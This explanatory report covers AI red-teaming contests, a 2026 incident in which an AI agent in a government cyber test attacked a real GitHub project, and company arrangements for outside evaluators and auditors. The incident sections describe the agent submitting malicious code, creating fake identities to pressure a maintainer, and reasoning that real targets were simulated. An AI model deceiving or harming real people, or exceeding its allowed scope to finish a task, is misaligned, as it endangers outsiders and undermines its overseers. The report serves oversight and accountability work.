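A government institute has a limited number of specialists. Anthropic combines their work with public bug bounties, which pay anyone who reports a weakness. It uses both because a crowd produces many varied reports, while specialists are better at finding subtle flaws.

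Gray Swan, a company that sells AI security services, ran a large crowdsourced red-teaming contest in spring 2025 with AISI's support. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes the results. Entrants attacked 22 AI agents in 44 realistic settings and tried to make them break their rules, for example by revealing private data or making a forbidden payment. More than 60,000 of the 1.8 million attempts succeeded.

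Only about 3% of attacks succeeded, but this rate makes the agents look much safer than they were. Most attempts in a contest are experiments, and entrants can try again after failing. Nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. The organisers then made a standard test from the most effective attacks and ran it on 19 models. Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, and larger or more capable models were not reliably more resistant.

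Crowdsourcing gives a company attackers who work differently from its own staff, which TrojAI lacked. But entrants focus on the weaknesses that prizes reward. A team such as AISI's is more likely to find a weakness that takes a month to discover or requires access to prototype safeguards.

### The July 2026 incident

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. An AI agent in a cybersecurity test had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on the code-sharing site GitHub. It had also created fake identities to pressure one of the project's maintainers into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

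AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for agents to break into. AISI ran seven models on them, for a total of 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). These percentages are rough because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts on GitHub, which later agents found and used.

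AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the unauthorised actions had begun on 25 July, three days earlier.

### Who set the conditions

AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would. It deliberately ran the models without the developers' cyber safeguards, which the companies allow trusted testers to switch off. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms AISI's account on both points.

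| What contributed to the incident | Whose part of the work |
|---|---|
| Open internet access | AISI |
| Cyber safeguards switched off | AISI, with the companies' permission |
| Faulty instructions that made the task look impossible by the intended route in some runs | AISI |
| No monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran | AISI |
| No explicit instruction to leave outsiders alone | AISI |
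| A model willing to deceive real people to finish a task | The developer, which was Anthropic for 17 of the 19 actions |

AISI admitted that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. It had some warning, having published its findings about cheating only a week before the alert. Cheating inside a test is much less serious than attacking a stranger's software, but both show that an agent may approach a task in ways its testers did not intend.

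The faulty instructions do not fully explain what happened, because some agents acted this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

As AISI stressed, the public cannot use these models in the configurations it tested, but the test was perhaps less unusual than that suggests. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to approved organisations for defensive security work, and iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that they receive it without the safety classifiers built into Fable 5, the company's widely available model.

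Anthropic had separately reported three incidents on 30 July in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. In those cases, an outside company's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, whereas the connection in AISI's test was deliberate. Anthropic had told the models that they were working in a simulation with no internet access.

### Who investigated, and what the replays showed

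AISI investigated first and published its incident report a week after the alert. On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic each published a further analysis. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (2026) calls this a joint review but also describes Anthropic's analysis as separate. *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Anthropic worked independently.

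AISI replayed the situation by giving Mythos 5 a summary of its actions so far, then either let the model continue or asked whether going ahead would be harmful. The model often answered that it would, but in other runs it went ahead anyway. Editing the summary to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected to the test did not reduce the rate of attacks. In its written reasoning, the model often wrongly concluded that the target was simulated, but it never mistook a simulated target for a real one. AISI called this "motivated reasoning".

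Anthropic replayed the transcript from a particular point and let several models continue. Kumari reports that Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of runs, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%.

These replays help to divide responsibility between AISI and Anthropic. The models behaved very differently in the same situation, so AISI's set-up was not enough to cause the attack, and a different model would probably have stopped. But AISI could have prevented the attack however Anthropic had trained the model, because no model could have reached GitHub from a closed network. The replays begin after the agent had already run into difficulty, so they cannot show how often a correctly configured test would have led to the same point.

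Anthropic also said that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, but those systems were not monitoring AISI's test. The companies had given AISI models without the usual safeguards, and AISI had not built a replacement for the monitoring that normally goes with them.

Each organisation had an interest in the outcome, because AISI was examining a test it had designed and Anthropic was examining a model it had trained. AISI said in August that it intended to have METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, carry out an independent review once they had agreed on its scope. METR's list of publications up to 5 November does not include such a review.

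The GitHub maintainer's caution did more than any technical barrier to stop the attack, but the maintainer had no part in any of these agreements. AISI told GitHub and the affected users before it published. Testers who connect an agent to the internet in effect make strangers part of the test, and the arrangements between companies and institutes had not provided for those strangers.

### What changed

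AISI announced several changes:

- Staff must now justify internet access for each test, and the cyber ranges will have finer controls over what agents can reach.
- New monitoring will watch tests as they run and can block actions that are out of scope.
- Additional checks will confirm that a task is solvable by the intended route.

It also searched for earlier cases it might have missed, and had scanned around 40,000 old transcripts by the time iTnews reported on the incident. On 28 September it published a test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that looked for the same kind of attack in simulations. The model carried out such attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models, so the problem affected more than one company. AISI described its security changes on 1 October and acknowledged that work remained.

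Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened containment and monitoring. It also kept its next model, Mythos 5.1, out of AISI's pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. In its own assessment, Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30% of Mythos 5.1's simulated runs, down from roughly 80% for the earlier model. AISI, which had exposed the problem, did not check this reported improvement before release.

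Anthropic may have had sound security reasons for a pause, given what had happened. But a voluntary agreement would also let a company withdraw a model because it expected a bad result, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which reason applied.

### Assessors inside the companies

In the second half of 2026, AI companies began letting outside researchers work inside their offices. This followed another July incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated, but they had only six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to review that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

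Earlier arrangements also gave companies more control over publication. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved which non-public information could appear in the public version.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing outside evaluators into the laboratories. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised them "employee-like access". On 15 October Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal systems. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, their access is broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and METR can publish without prior approval.

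OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations a month later. Each has a narrower task:

- Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. A broader test of OpenAI's monitoring is still under discussion.
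- Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which measure whether models behave as intended.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

The White House had by then secured a promise of outside auditors, so the rules at the end of 2026 varied a good deal.

| Arrangement | What the company can hold back | What the outsider can publish |
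|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model design | Its assessments, without approval, and its opinion of any redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Two reports, with an explanation of how redactions affected them |
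| METR at OpenAI | Confidential information | Its findings, after redaction |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Confidential information and results about models that OpenAI uses only internally | Its other findings, after redaction |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Confidential information | Lessons and findings as the work goes on |
| Auditors under the White House accord | No public rule | No public rule. They report to a committee of the company's board |

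The right to comment on redactions is valuable because it lets readers know when something is missing and exposes the company to criticism for unreasonable cuts. If Anthropic removes a paragraph, METR can describe in general terms what kind of information is missing and say whether it agrees with the decision, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Apollo has a similar right at OpenAI.

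Apollo has less freedom to publish what it learns in conversation. The newsletter writer thezvi quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been switched off for a week, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently, perhaps from the monitor's records. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how that limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and mistakes, but it also gives the company influence over evidence it would prefer not to see published.

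### Access matters as much as the right to publish

Most criticism of OpenAI's arrangement is about what the assessors will be able to find out. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. The assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees at all. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's task is narrower than METR had proposed.

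OpenAI had also recently fired three safety researchers, including the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident. According to thezvi, the stated reasons involved inappropriate sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the firings were justified, they could make other employees more cautious about talking to assessors. All three see the new programme as a retreat from Altman's promise.

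OpenAI replied that there are no established standards for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. The company also has secrets to protect, and the assessors will see unreleased models, training data and source code that few outsiders have seen. The parent organisation of Mother Jones, one of the harsher critics, is suing OpenAI.

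The criticism is still largely right, because an assessor who can examine only an agreed list of materials can test the claims a company chooses to make but is unlikely to discover a problem that nobody mentioned. thezvi notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments. METR's staff at Anthropic are better placed to notice something unexpected, because Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

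Anthropic has three levels of evaluator, each with different terms, and in October METR was the only organisation at the top level. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without permission.

Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators place permanently inside large banks. The daily work is similar, but bank inspectors have legal authority and a bank cannot ask them to leave, whereas METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it. Under this arrangement, METR has already published an independent assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.

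### Auditors for the White House

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of control. A company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and a committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

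On 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Their board committees aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance, and the companies are to have minimum standards for internal controls by then.

The auditor's job differs from that of AISI or an embedded researcher. AISI attacks a safeguard to see whether it fails, while an auditor may only need to confirm that the company has a safeguard, runs it and responds to its warnings. A company could pass such an audit with a monitor that a skilled attacker would get past. The minimum standards are due a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so the auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should measure.

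OpenAI has said that its four embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. It is unclear whether the assessments would count as the required audit or whether OpenAI will also hire a separate auditor. This matters to the public because the embedded assessors plan to publish, while the accord apparently does not require an auditor to do so. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulations. President Trump called it morally binding, but a company that missed the December deadline would not be breaking the law.
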